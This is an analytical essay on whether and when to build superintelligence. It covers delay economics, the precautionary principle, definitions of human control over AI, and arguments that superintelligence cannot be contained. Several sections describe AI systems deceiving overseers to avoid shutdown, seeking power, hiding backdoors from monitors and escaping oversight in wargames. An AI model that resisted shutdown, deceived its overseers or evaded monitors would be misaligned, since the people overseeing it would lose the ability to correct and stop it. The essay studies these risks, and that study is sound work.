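In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann dismissed the search for automatically safe kinds of progress and trusted instead in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Such trial and error works as long as people can correct their mistakes. Air travel became safe because investigators learned from each crash, but a disaster with superintelligence might leave nobody to investigate it.

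The best reason to think trial and error might still work is that AI may improve gradually, so people could learn from weaker systems what stronger ones would do. But people cannot learn how a system would behave if it were strong enough to escape correction by watching it while it is too weak to do so. They may therefore lack evidence about the systems for which they most need it.

People can also learn by studying the problem before they build anything. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) shows how economists can value this, using the example of a wilderness that might be developed. Developers who wait can still build later, but nobody can restore the wilderness once they have built on it. If people may soon learn how much the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone has extra value because they can then act on what they learn.

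Economists call one benefit of delay quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. It does not depend on fear, and even someone indifferent to risk should take it into account.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that building a superintelligence now has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 1,000. Suppose also that waiting causes a loss of 5.

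| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10 |
| Never build | 0 |
| Wait, learn which case holds, build only if it is safe | 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85 |
| Wait, learn nothing, do not build | −5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, build anyway | −10 − 5 = −15 |

Waiting for an answer is worth 85, because people then get the benefit if building is safe and avoid the loss if it isn't. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning, given that people wait, from the net value of waiting. Here, learning is worth 90. The net value of waiting rather than building now is 95, which is the 90 from learning plus the avoided expected loss of 10, minus the 5 lost by waiting.

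Waiting can be the right choice even when building now has a positive expected value. If the probability of disaster were only 0.05, building at once would have an expected value of 45, but waiting and learning would have one of 90. Waiting can also be worthwhile when it might not produce an answer. In the original example, it beats giving up altogether if the chance of an answer is better than 1 in 18.

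If people learn nothing by waiting, however, they face the same choice as before and have lost 5. Even a wait that ends in an answer can last too long. At a loss of 5 per year, an eighteen-year wait would cancel out the answer's entire value.

The calculation also needs a finite figure for the loss, which anyone who treats human control as an absolute condition would reject.

Whether delay is worthwhile therefore depends on what people can learn during it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI, and safety research. In the main scenario, developing AI at full speed brings a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months. To stay within a strict safety limit, the company would have to make its final model about 57 times less dangerous than it would be without safety research.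 This would take at least 17 months, even if all the company's computing power went to safety research. If that research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, and a rival could use that time to catch up.

These figures are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so the most important number in the case for waiting is unknown. Some danger would also remain during a pause, because companies would keep running the models they already have.

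### Who has to prove what

The last step of the argument puts the burden of proof on the builder. This step comes from the precautionary principle, which many scholars trace to Jonas. *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand, 2019) examines that connection.

The precautionary principle has a weak and a strong form. Governments adopted a weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective precautions where damage could be serious or irreversible. A government could comply by paying for safety tests while AI companies carried on as before. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, takes the strong form and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

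Technological conservatives need the strong form, at least for superintelligence. The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) applies the same thinking to AI, arguing that governments should set conservative limits because nobody knows where the catastrophic thresholds lie, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to make them act.

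The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including precautions. Banning superintelligence because it might kill everyone might leave people without a cure for the next pandemic, and nobody can prove that the ban is harmless. In Sunstein's view, people think the principle gives them an answer only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

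This objection defeats strong precaution as a rule for all risks, but it is weaker against a rule reserved for catastrophes, and Sunstein himself has defended a limited rule of that kind. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, argued in 2006 that people may choose the option with the least bad worst case if they cannot trust their estimates of probability, care little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and could face an unacceptable outcome if they choose otherwise. Opponents of superintelligence can plausibly argue that nobody knows the probabilities and that extinction is unacceptable, but the second condition is hard to meet because people would care about gains such as a cure for cancer or ageing.

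Max More, one of Joy's critics, proposed the opposite rule in 2004. Under his proactionary principle, the freedom to innovate is valuable, and whoever wants to restrict it bears the burden of proof. Anyone who proposes a ban must count the benefits it would prevent, which are easy to miss because nobody keeps a record of the patients an uninvented drug would have saved.

Max More is right that a ban also harms people. But his guidelines also give irreversible effects priority over temporary ones, and superintelligence might be the clearest case of a technology with irreversible effects. The freedom to innovate is also most valuable while people can still change course, and they could not do that if they had lost control of superintelligence.

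### The people who die in the meantime

Kurzweil asked Joy who would tell cancer patients that research had stopped, and Bostrom has now tried to calculate what would be lost by waiting. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the fear of losing control. Yet in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that even people who think superintelligence very dangerous may have reason to want it fairly soon. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may sensibly accept an operation that could kill him because he will die without it. This comparison directly challenges Jonas's rule, since a fatal illness is not a bearable condition.

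The simplest version of the model compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. Without it, people have 40 years left to live on average. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it lengthens the expected life of people now alive when

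(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

A more realistic version lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Every year of waiting costs lives but makes the launch safer, and the best time to launch is when another year's deaths would outweigh another year's progress. In the basic model, people face a constant yearly death rate m₀ of 1/40 before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 after it, and the risk of catastrophe shrinks at a constant rate k. On these assumptions, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

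(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, this comes to about 19%. Anyone who followed the model would therefore launch a superintelligence that had nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays for different starting risks:

| Risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
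|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Research justifies the longest delays when it is slow but still useful. Very productive research soon makes further delay unnecessary, and there is no reason to wait for research that achieves nothing.

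Some results depend heavily on how people value the future. When Bostrom discounts later years by 3% a year, the best delay for a starting risk of 50% and yearly progress of 1% rises from zero to 29 years. It falls back to zero if he also assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now.

He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have an AGI to study. In his scenarios, this research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the year after that. On these assumptions, people should reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching it widely, usually for some months or a few years, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". To a technological conservative, this plan puts the pause at the most dangerous moment, when the system already exists and safety depends on people's ability to contain it.

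Adding safety tests to the model brings it closer to quasi-option value, because people can then wait for results instead of fixing a launch date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. The drop in risk is small partly because the modeled tests are crude and usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

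Bostrom does not present any of this as a policy, and he warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance suddenly when it ends. A temporary pause may also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

### The assumptions behind the numbers

The most important assumption is that only people alive now count. Extinction then counts only as the deaths of about eight billion people, so ordinary deaths weigh heavily against delay. If the aim is instead for humanity to survive, ordinary deaths no longer count against delay, and only other threats of extinction do. Suppose, for illustration, that these threats amount to 0.1% a year. If the risk from launching starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is then about 29 years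 instead of 8 months, and the risk at launch is just under 1%.

Bostrom had argued in 2003 that delaying for a very long time could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if it made extinction less likely, but he left that perspective for later work. Even so, concern for humanity as a whole does not require waiting until the risk is zero. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

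The basic model also overstates the death rate early in a delay. The 170,000 deaths a day come to about 0.8% of the world's population each year, but the model uses 2.5% because it converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant yearly rate. At the lower rate, if the risk from AI fell by a tenth each year, people would wait until it reached about 6% instead of 19%. The risk they would accept would rise as people now alive grew older, but from a starting risk of 20% they would still wait years rather than months.

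In the simplest version of the model, even 20 extra years would justify a 33% risk, so the figure of 1,400 years matters less than the model's treatment of death as the worst outcome. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that a few powerful people might use an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever, which could be worse than death. Another argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality.

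The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the model counts people's well-being but leaves out most of their preferences, such as many people's wish for humanity to continue after their own deaths. He thinks most people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would sooner call the question absurd than answer 95% or even 1%. He also complains that the paper never mentions consent, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence.

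In the online discussion, Bostrom replied to similar criticism that a calculation about living people can be one part of a fuller moral view, and that governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. Both points are fair, but neither answers the complaint about consent, which is that a company launching a superintelligence would be choosing for everyone, unlike a patient who chooses his own operation.

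Technological conservatives can also try to reduce the harm done by waiting. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify a longer delay. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, because most people could then expect to be alive to benefit. Specialised medical AI might help achieve this, though he doubts that it would reduce deaths quickly, since new treatments need long trials and take years to spread around the world. But some of the same obstacles would slow a superintelligence's first cures, so the figure of 170,000 deaths a day overstates how many deaths a short pause would cause.

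## What it means for an AI system to be controllable

The case for caution depends heavily on the fear that people would lose control of a superintelligence, yet those who warn of this rarely say what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) makes this criticism of academics, AI companies and governments, and raises the concern that they may be trying to solve a problem nobody has defined.

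Controllability has five parts, whatever goals an AI system has:

- Understanding: people can tell what the system is doing and why, at least well enough to notice when something has gone wrong.
- Directing: they can set its tasks and limits, and it keeps to them.
- Correcting: they can change its goals or behaviour when they find a fault.
- Stopping: they can halt it without causing a disaster.
- Keeping these abilities: they can still do all of this years later, when the system has changed and they have come to rely on it.

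People can have some of these abilities without the others. A hospital might be able to switch off a scheduling program whose decisions nobody there understands, or it might understand a fault in the program but be unable to correct it.

Engineers use narrower terms for some of this. As Yampolskiy (2020) explains in *On Controllability of AI*, they call a system observable if someone can work out its internal state from its outputs, and controllable if some signal can move it into any of its possible states. These terms correspond roughly to understanding and directing. Unlike older machines, an advanced AI system might talk an engineer into leaving it running, which is why the fifth part matters so much more for AI.

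### One command, four kinds of control

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does | What the car decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway | Almost nothing |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder | Where it is safe to stop |
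| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop | What the passenger is trying to achieve |
| Delegated | Waits for no command and stops at a gym, because it judges that the passenger would benefit from a workout | What is good for the passenger |

The passenger has the most authority under explicit control, but having her orders obeyed could also get her killed. Under delegated control she may be safer and healthier, but the car is in charge. Yampolskiy concludes that humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both". He expects AI systems to gain autonomy and people to lose control as capability rises, and thinks the best available compromise is to give up some capability for some control. He also makes the stronger claim that nobody could ever combine complete control with complete safety.

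The trade-off is real, but the table does not simply run from more control to less. Someone who tells a car to stop usually wants to survive, so a car that looks for the hard shoulder carries out her wishes better than one that halts in traffic. Under aligned control, the car may guess that she needs a toilet. She is still directing it if it pulls over when she says "No, here, I'm going to be sick", but she has lost control if it drives on because it is confident that it knows best, even if it is right. A system can use a lot of judgment and remain controllable, as long as people can overrule it.

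### Corrigibility

AI researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts being overruled in this way. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out four requirements. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the system tends to repair it or at least tell the programmers. It also preserves their ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

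These requirements are hard to meet because a system with almost any goal will achieve more of it by continuing to run. Soares and colleagues studied the problem in a small model where an agent acts, its programmers decide whether to press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. The agent earns points for its task if the programmers don't press the button, and for shutting down if they do. The designers have to choose how many points a shutdown should earn.

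Suppose, with invented numbers, that the task is worth 10 points and that the programmers press the button half the time. The agent could deceive them so that they press it only 10% of the time, or provoke them so that they press it 90% of the time. Either trick distracts it from the task, which is then worth only 9 points. If shutting down earns c points, the agent expects these scores:

| What the agent does | Expected score |
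|---|---|
| Leaves the programmers alone | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c |
| Deceives them into not pressing | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c |
| Provokes them into pressing | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c |

The agent does better by deceiving the programmers than by leaving them alone if c is below 7.75, and does better by provoking them if c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that a low enough reward for shutting down gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, while a high enough reward gives it a reason to cause shutdown, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose.

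Setting c at 10, the best score available without a shutdown, makes the agent indifferent to the button, so it has no reason to use either trick. But it also has no reason to repair a broken button or to fit one to the machines it builds. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that shuts down on command, neither prevents nor causes the command, builds only successors that also obey it, and otherwise gets on with its task. They found no design that met all these requirements.

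They also rejected penalising deception as a remedy. They argued that a penalty would give the agent a reason to search for ways of misleading people that its definition of deception did not cover. They compared such a penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. In their view, designers should build a system that has no reason to resist, and failure to make it corrigible is reason enough to abandon the project. Technological conservatives impose much the same condition, though these researchers reached it by working on a technical problem.

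The model shows why control could fail in an agent that maximises a single fixed score, but finding out whether real AI systems behave like this requires testing them.

### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners who wanted limits on autonomous weapons popularized the phrase "meaningful human control" before anyone had explained exactly what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it using the philosophy of free will and moral responsibility. They proposed two necessary conditions, which they called tracking and tracing.

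Tracking means the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts, and would have acted differently if those had been different. One example of a failure to track is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It sorted its pictures correctly but would have labeled any husky in the snow a wolf. A good test score is therefore weak evidence that a system tracks what its users care about.

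Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, because nobody understands both.

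A system that meets both conditions can still be used to do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count a weapon as under control even when a commander uses it for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war, and they therefore hold the commander culpable.

Their account does not specify whose reasons a system should track. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) considers this question for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. It warns that an agent can perfectly track the reasons closest to it but fail to track more distant ones. For example, an AI purchasing agent might follow a manager's every instruction to cut costs while ignoring the company's safety rules.

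Technological conservatives need a definition of control that requires more than tracking and tracing. A missile that nobody can recall could meet both conditions if the commander understood it and chose the target for good reasons. Control before launch may be enough for a single missile, but it would be a poor substitute for being able to stop a superintelligence, because its makers could not foresee what it would do.

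### The duty of oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act sets practical requirements for human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used to select job applicants. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

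The law is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from this requirement as disproportionate.

Article 14 is more concrete than philosophers or AI theorists about understanding, correcting and stopping an AI system. But it treats the system as a product that may malfunction or be misused, and it has no equivalent of the rule that a system must not interfere with its own off switch. It also requires oversight in proportion to the system's risk and autonomy, but sets no limit beyond which a system would be too hard to oversee and so should not be built.

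### Controllable but misaligned, aligned but uncontrollable

Most faulty software is misaligned but easy to control. Soares and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. It met the specification as written but not its purpose, and the researchers could simply unplug it.

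The reverse case, which is less familiar, is a system that behaves as intended but can't be controlled. An AI system might run a country's water supply exactly as its makers intended, but on so many machines that nobody could shut it down. People would have clean water, but if they later decided to restore a dried-up river at the expense of irrigation, they could do so only if the system complied. People change their minds, and sometimes find that what they originally intended was a mistake. Burke's demand for a means of correcting the plan would therefore apply to this system even before anything had gone wrong.

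OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists undermining human control as an example of misalignment, so by that definition a fully aligned system would never do it. The definition does not close the gap, because a system can, like the imaginary water system, be too widespread to switch off without undermining anyone. A system might also behave well even if people could not force it to, and OpenAI separately says that people must be able to intervene in autonomous systems and deactivate them.

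### Obedience, speed and approval

A system can obey every command and still weaken its users' control by changing what they want. Suppose an assistant's suggestions gradually lead its user to buy things, hold opinions and make requests that she would once have rejected. She can still direct it and switch it off, but she no longer wants to. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) excludes such cases from corrigibility by requiring an agent to follow its overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer.

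"Inappropriately" is hard to define, because a good teacher also changes what people want. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a brainwashed person's behaviour responds to someone else's reasons, not her own. A teacher, by contrast, can explain what she is doing, and a pupil who understands it can refuse. This suggests a workable test. The user is no longer really directing the assistant if she could not discover its influence, or would reject that influence if she did.

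People can keep control of a system that acts faster than they can react. Modern airliners have systems that steer them away from a collision within a split second, and the normal policy is to let the system act, though the pilot can override it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the pilot exercises much of his control before the flight, by checking the system or relying on others who have checked it, and that its designers have a duty to make such checks possible. This works because engineers can test the system on a narrow task and because the pilot resumes control of the aircraft moments later. If a system could do something irreversible in those moments, and nobody could test it under the same conditions first, advance checks would give people little control. Wiener's warning about machines that finish acting before anyone understands them applies to such systems.

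An approval step can look like control without providing any. Suppose a bank requires a manager to sign every loan that an AI system proposes, and the manager signs 300 a day and never refuses one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, borrowing a phrase from two defence analysts, say that a person is not in control if the job consists of "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". The proposals might all be good, but the bank could test whether the manager is checking them by including some loans that should be refused and counting how many he signs. Telling him about automation bias, as Article 14 envisages, would not give him time to read each file. A second signature would help only if the second person did not assume that the first had checked.

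Competition gives banks a reason to let such checks weaken. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that companies that keep strict human oversight will lose ground to companies that hand more decisions to AI, because AI decides faster and will eventually decide better. Managers may therefore stop exercising control long before anyone formally takes it from them.

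### Losing influence without any disobedience

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

At present, they say, economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so they cannot neglect them completely. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour and about 70% is consumer spending, so the economy largely consists of people producing things for other people. If AI took over the work, most people would lose their wages, and with them most of their say in what the economy produces.

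Governments could become less dependent on people too. Political scientists use the term "rentier states" for countries funded mainly by income such as oil revenue, whose rulers need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. If it also had automated police and armed forces, it would not have to worry about officers refusing orders. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was.

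Attempts to protect people in one area can weaken them in another. For example, a government could share out AI profits as a basic income, but citizens would depend on the state for their living when the state no longer depended on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay rich while losing their influence, or might eventually be unable to afford land and energy because AI-run businesses could outbid them. Early prosperity would be little reassurance, because in one simplified model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

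Nobody has shown that this will happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume technological progress will continue, when a war, a depression or a political revolt might interrupt it. Towns were still able to vote against data centres in 2026, and some did. The comparison with oil states is also imperfect, since Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that every oil state has still needed human officials and police, and that AI might remove that need. But that would be unprecedented, and researchers do not yet have good ways to measure how much influence people are losing.

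If it did happen, every AI system might still meet the first four parts of the definition of controllability, because each owner could understand, direct, correct and stop their own system. The fifth part would not hold for society as a whole, because a company that switched its system off would lose to its rivals, and a country that switched them all off might be unable to feed itself. Butler and Kaczynski described the same problem.

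### Markets and states

By a strict standard, people do not control markets or states either. Nobody understands the whole of a modern economy, and a government can close a stock exchange for a day but cannot stop all trade. Voters can remove a government only by acting together.

Chin and colleagues define control broadly enough to cover these cases, as the ability to set goals that are achievable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. Whoever is in control must be able to set and revise goals, continuously observe, decide and act, respond to obstacles, and keep subordinates' goals roughly aligned with their own. Even a powerful finance ministry can't do this properly if its statistics arrive two years late. Control in this sense comes in degrees and always belongs to someone in particular. People can also lose it without an AI system gaining it, if AI disrupts something they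 depend on. Chin and colleagues point out that such losses have long been possible with AI far less capable than superintelligence.

People have reason to insist on more direct control over AI than over markets and states, though a sceptic might conclude that technological conservatives demand from AI what people have never had from their own institutions. Markets and states work through people, who act at human speed and can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues add that societies which failed to meet basic human needs have eventually collapsed, because they still relied on the people they were failing. Citizens can tolerate loose control over a market partly because the market depends on them, but they would not have that protection from an AI system that could do without them.

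A ban on superintelligence would not prevent gradual disempowerment, because a society could still hand its work to weaker AI systems one at a time, each with a working off switch. This is awkward for technological conservatives. Anyone who objects to superintelligence because people would lose control also has a reason to limit how far institutions depend on ordinary AI. Doing without a technology for a while, as Winner suggests, would show how far this dependence had gone. For example, if a tax office had to go a month without its AI systems and could not collect taxes, it would have little choice but to keep using them.

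## Whether a superintelligence could be controlled

Some technological conservatives think that people could never control a superintelligence, which would justify a permanent ban. Others think only that nobody yet knows how, which justifies waiting for a solution. Yampolskiy (2022) makes both claims in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, noting that the possibility of controlling AGI or superintelligence "has not been formally established" and then arguing that nobody could fully control advanced AI.

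### A proof about checking programs

The best-known argument that a superintelligence could not be controlled comes from the theory of computation. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety check that people would run before letting a superintelligence act. The check, Harm(R, D), takes a program R and the data D that R would receive about the world. It answers yes if running R on D would harm people, and no otherwise. A second procedure, Control(R, D), runs the program only if the answer is no. The question is whether anyone could write a version of Harm that always finishes and is right about every program.

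Nobody can, because such a check would also solve the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. The argument has five steps:

1. Take any program T and any input I, without knowing whether T will stop.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I in isolation, where it can hurt nobody, and then does something that harms people.
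3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful action only if T stops, so it harms people exactly when T stops.
4. Suppose that a perfect Harm check existed. Applied to HaltHarm, it would answer yes if T stops and no if T runs for ever.
5. The check would then solve the halting problem for every program and input. Turing proved that impossible, so no perfect Harm check exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program on any input. Checking the machine would then be as hard as checking every program, so they conclude that total containment is impossible. They add that a 1953 theorem by Henry Gordon Rice extends the result to any non-trivial property of what programs do. No general test could therefore determine whether a machine was superintelligent.

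### Particular programs and cautious checks

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, accepts the theorem but denies that it makes safe AI impossible. As CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can still be proved. Engineers likewise prove properties of particular programs, including an operating system, and write programs in ways that make proof easier. They could also design an AI that never runs arbitrary programs.

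Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified, works only for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They think a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way. CSER answers that even these problems are not arbitrary.

CSER's logic is right, but its answer offers little practical reassurance. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which developers train on data instead of writing line by line. Nobody can verify a large neural network the way engineers verify an operating system, and no one has defined "harm to people" precisely enough for a proof. CSER itself warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

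People can sometimes solve particular cases of a problem that no general procedure can solve, but doing so can take decades, as the busy beaver puzzle shows. Among simple machines with a given number of internal states, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, describes the leading candidate with five states, which two researchers discovered in 1989 and which stops after 47,176,870 steps. In 2016 about 40 other five-state machines were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that the 1989 candidate was the winner and used a computer to check the proof.

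The theorem also rules out only a check that is right about every program. A more cautious check could approve only the programs it can prove harmless and block the rest. It would block many harmless programs, perhaps including every useful superintelligence, but it would never approve a harmful one. Technological conservatives ask for much the same thing when they put the burden of proof on the builder.

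People could also accept a check that is occasionally wrong. Alfonseca and colleagues say that approximate methods would, at best, have a very small error rate, but never zero. Most people accept a higher error rate from ordinary software. In the 2016 version, the researchers observe that nobody has proved that opening an application on a phone won't set off a chain of events leading to nuclear war, and people use their phones anyway. But a small error rate is harder to accept when a single error might be irreversible.

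Even perfect prediction of harm would not be enough for control, and people can sometimes control what they cannot predict. Alfonseca told Yuan (2021), a reporter for the technology site Synced, that he expects full control of AGI to be impossible too, and asked whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Nobody can, but laws and prisons work tolerably well because no single criminal is much stronger than everyone else. Computability theory cannot establish whether similar measures would work on a superintelligence, because that depends on how powerful it would be relative to everyone else.

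### Speed, complexity and incentives

In "Control Inversion" (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, argues that the superintelligent AI agents people are racing to create would absorb power. He is a committed opponent of AGI and had already called for closing the gates to it in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). His summary of the later paper lists requirements for meaningful control that closely match understanding, directing, correcting and stopping. He gives three reasons why a superintelligence would not meet them.

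His first reason is that a superintelligence whose goals conflicted with its makers' goals would be an opponent that was faster and better at strategy than they were. He thinks the makers would lose, no matter what restrictions they had started with. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts this with other accidents. A plane crash or a nuclear meltdown can do terrible damage, but the wreckage does not resist the people who clean it up, whereas a capable agent that sought power would work against every attempt to stop it.

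Aguirre's second reason applies even to a perfectly loyal system. He imagines a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of her company. While she slept for eight hours, the company would do 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks. Clark (2025) writes in *Import AI 435* that her well-meaning staff could not keep waiting for her, so they would find ways to route decisions around her. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build such systems, finds the analogy "quite persuasive".

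Aguirre also illustrates the gap in understanding by asking readers to imagine being a newly created AGI whose maker is a potted fern. The AGI is devoted to the fern, has some notes from it and can ask it one question a week. It would still have to make most decisions itself, and it is hard to see in what sense the fern would be in charge.

The analogy neglects one remedy, which is that the executive could forbid the company to do anything irreversible until she had read the file and signed it. This would work as long as the staff obeyed and she could understand what she was signing. But the company would lose most of its speed, and a rival whose chief executive signed everything unread would overtake it.

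The second reason therefore depends partly on the third, which is that companies and countries have incentives to loosen control. They are racing one another, and delegating saves them money and time. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) reduce the point to three premises they call plausible but not certain: people will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents; perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, which may still look good enough to deploy; and some imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over people.

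Incentives can change, so this third reason shows at most that people will lose control if they carry on as they are. Aguirre concedes that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory, if people built it from formally verified systems, took extreme care and increased its capability gradually. He thinks this would require a nearly complete reversal of how companies now work. He also expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to be fast, because even a modestly superhuman system would have several ways to improve itself, leaving little time for that reversal.

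### Testing weak overseers against strong systems

Aguirre's argument relies on analogies, but Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure part of the problem in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Scalable oversight means using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. AI companies hope this will extend human control, because the weaker system can work at the stronger one's speed. Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which an overseer, the "Guard", tries to catch or stop an opponent, the "Houdini".

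They scored the players with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points lower than an opponent wins one game in eleven. Each model received one rating as overseer and another as opponent. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat while a model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and levels off when extra intelligence no longer helps.

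The table gives their estimates for an opponent whose general rating is 400 points above the overseer's.

| Game | What happens | Overseer's estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two debaters argue opposite answers, and a judge picks one | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | The opponent hides a flaw in a program, and the overseer inspects the program | 10.0% |
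| Wargames | An AI at an imaginary company tries to escape over five simulated months, and a monitor tries to prevent it | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time in Debate, which makes its result look much better than the others. As the gap widens, the overseer's chances keep falling in most of the games but level off near 50% in Debate.

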